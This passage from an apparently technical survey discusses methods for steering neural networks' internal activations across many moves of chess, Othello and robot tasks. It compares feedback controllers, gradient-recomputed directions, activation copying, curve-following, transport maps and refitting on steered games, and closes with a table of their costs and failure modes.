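King safety in chess depends on both the agent's move and the opponent's reply, whereas the height of a robot's arm depends mainly on what the arm has just done. A controller that receives only the error in king safety can't distinguish which of the two caused it.

Suppose a controller with the same three gains tries to make the king less safe, but the opponent keeps exchanging the pieces that could attack the king, so the error stays at 1 for 20 moves. Then the opponent attacks, the king becomes less safe than intended, and the error changes to −1. The three terms are now −4, 9.5 and −2, so the controller still pushes to make the king less safe, with a strength of 3.5, even though the king is already in danger. Engineers call this integral windup. Limiting the sum of past errors or resetting it after a major change on the board would help.

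A controller also has less time to correct itself in chess. Babu and colleagues allow 900 steps per task, while a chess game lasts about 40 moves, and the agent can't undo the loss of a queen. An opponent who understood the rule could also exploit it by making threats that strengthen or weaken the edit. A learned controller might handle the replies it met in training, but the Go experiments suggest that a new opponent could still find a way to exploit it.

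### A new direction for each position

Changing the strength doesn't help much if the vector points the wrong way. In the earlier example, a vector raised the attack's score in some positions and lowered it in others. A direction recomputed correctly for each position would raise the score by 1 in all of them.

One way to recompute the direction is to follow a probe's gradient. Li and colleagues chose the board they wanted Othello-GPT to represent, measured the probe's loss L for that board, and changed the activations by

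h′ = h − α∇L(h)

They repeated this edit at successive layers.

Recomputing the edit with a linear probe would be much like adding a fixed vector. If the probe has weight vector w and gives the desired answer a probability of p, the loss is −log p and its gradient is −(1 − p)w. With step size α, the edit always points along w, and only its size changes, from 0.5αw at p = 50% to 0.01αw at p = 99%. The direction can change only if the probe is non-linear or the gradient is taken through the network's later layers. Li and colleagues used non-linear probes because their linear ones misclassified at least 20% of squares, while the best non-linear ones misclassified 1.7%. Their edits worked very well, even for impossible boards, but were tested only on single positions.

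Recomputing the edit doesn't help if the probe learned the wrong thing. In the small world with two routes to a goal, the source of the direction mattered far more than whether it was recomputed. Poupart and colleagues tested K-Steer, which follows a non-linear classifier's gradient from the current activations. It raised the preference for the upper route from 43% to only 45%. Their own fixed vector, built from the gradients of the actions taken, raised it to 82%.

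Sandmann and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 positions in Leela and averaged them into one vector. An experimenter could instead compute a new gradient for the current position at each move. This would need no probe, but each move would require a backward pass through the network and Stockfish's concept score for the board after every legal move. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, and their edits were large. Averaging may cancel quirks of individual positions, so a gradient from one strange position could be less reliable than the average.

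### Copying activations from another position

Davis and colleagues added activations from six symbols later in the same chess game, which might seem safer because the network actually produced them. They compared this, at the same strength, with using a probe to delete a piece, and measured how much probability the network gave to legal moves.

| Edit | Board used to judge legality | Probability of legal moves |
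|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 |
| Probe vector | Original with the piece removed | 0.888 |
| Later activations | Original | 0.550 |
| Later activations | Later position | 0.620 |

This is a harsh test of copying because the researchers added the later activations to the current ones instead of replacing them, which mixed two positions. The positions also had different players to move, since six symbols normally make up three single moves. The failure shows that mixing natural activations can produce unnatural ones, but it is weaker evidence about a clean replacement.

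Replacement at a single layer can fail too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) replaced a language model's activations at one layer with those from the target task. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing them in all the remaining layers. A move-history game network could behave similarly, since its later layers can still draw on the unedited game record. In a network that takes only the current board, replacing all the activations after some layer would give the move for the other position, and that move might not be legal on the current board.

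### Staying close to familiar activations

Wurgaft and colleagues steer along a fitted curve, such as the loop for the days of the week, and recompute the direction as they go. On a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a straight edit points along (−1, 1) and passes through (0.5, 0.5), well inside the circle. An edit that follows the curve moves by about (−0.29, 0.71) in the first half and (−0.71, 0.29) in the second.

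Across four language tasks, the outputs along the curved paths were on average about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight paths, by the paper's measure. The researchers also trained a network to predict images of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

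These tests replace activations with points on the curve. Doing the same in Chess-GPT, with a curve for player skill, could erase the model's representation of the board along with its old skill estimate. An experimenter would probably need to add only the difference between two points on the curve, which would preserve the board representation. But this would also preserve whatever was unusual about the activations, so the edit wouldn't return a drifted position's activations to their usual range.

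Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, go further and use stored activations to steer robots. To slow a robot down, they first collect activations from fast and slow movements, then compute a map that matches the fast set to the slow set with as little total movement as possible. At each step, the method does the following:

- A probe checks whether the movement is already slow. If it is, the activations stay as they are.
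- Otherwise, the method finds the stored fast activations P(h) nearest to the current ones, and looks up the slow activations T(P(h)) that the map assigns to them.
- It then blends the two: h′ = (1 − α)h + αT(P(h)).

Suppose the current activations are (2.4, 1.8), the nearest stored ones are (2, 2), and the map sends those to (0, 1). With α = 0.5, the result is (1.2, 1.4).

On tasks with longer sequences of actions, this slowed the robot and lowered its success rate from 96% to 90%. Reducing vertical movement did more harm, because an arm that stayed too low couldn't lift an object into a basket. Fixed vectors were much less reliable, and edits meant to raise a feature often moved it in the same direction as edits meant to lower it. In one network, a linear probe could separate fast from slow activations almost perfectly, but the two sets had different shapes, so no single shift could turn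 one into the other.

Chess positions pose a harder problem for this method because the search always returns a nearest neighbour, however different it is. At α = 1, the network would choose its move using activations adapted from another board. At α = 0.5, it would use a mixture, as in the copying experiment. An experimenter could at least measure the distance from h to P(h) and skip the edit when it is too large.

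### Refitting probes and vectors on steered games

If the tools fail because they never saw the positions that steering produces, the natural remedy is to collect those positions. DAgger does this for imitation learning, and a version for steering would work as follows:

1. Play steered games against several opponents and save the positions.
2. Label the concept in each position from the board, using an engine where necessary.
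3. Run the network on those positions without the edit, and refit the probe and vector on the old and new data together.
4. Play again with the new edit, which will produce a different set of positions, and repeat.

Adding the new data without balancing the groups can distort a vector made from averages. Suppose drift shifts the activations by δ, and steered games supply 80% of the "aggressive" examples but only 10% of the "quiet" ones. The difference between the averages is then v + 0.7δ, so the new vector would also push the network towards activations typical of drifted games. Using the same share of steered positions in both groups, matched by move number, would remove most of this effect.

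Statistical reweighting can avoid the need for new games, but it works badly over many moves. Poupart and colleagues can reweight recorded actions by how likely the policy is to choose them, but they acknowledge that this doesn't correct for differences in the situations reached. A full correction multiplies the ratios of new to old move probabilities for every move so far. If each ratio were 1.2, a game would have a weight of about 237 after 30 moves, and a few such games would dominate the estimate. Steered chess games take little compute to play, so collecting new ones is probably easier.

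None of the chess and Othello steering studies discussed so far refits its probes or vectors on steered games. The closest example is the controller that Babu and colleagues train on steered robot runs, but it learns how strongly to set ten fixed units, not a new direction.

### Choosing between the methods

An experimenter can combine these methods, for instance by recomputing the direction and then limiting the change in move probabilities. The table compares them separately.

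| Method | What it needs to know | Cost | Failure it repairs | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same edit | A vector and strength that work in ordinary positions | Almost none | The effect wears off after one move | The vector or strength no longer suits the position |
| Rescale by move number | The best strength at each stage of ordinary games | Tests before play | The best strength differs between the opening and later play | The position is unusual for its move number |
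| Rescale by readout or feedback | An accurate readout and a sensible target | A reading at each move, plus training for a learned controller | The edit is too strong or too weak | The readout is wrong, or the opponent caused the error |
| Rescale by change in move probabilities | How sharply the probabilities respond to the vector | Extra gradient calculations at each move | The edit changes the probabilities too much or too little | The changed moves don't serve the purpose |
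| Recompute the direction | A probe, concept score or stored activations that suit the position | A gradient or a search at each move | The vector points the wrong way | The information behind the new direction is wrong |
| Refit on steered games | Correct labels for the new positions | Many games, repeated after each change to the edit | The tools fail in positions that steering has already reached | A new edit or opponent leads somewhere else |
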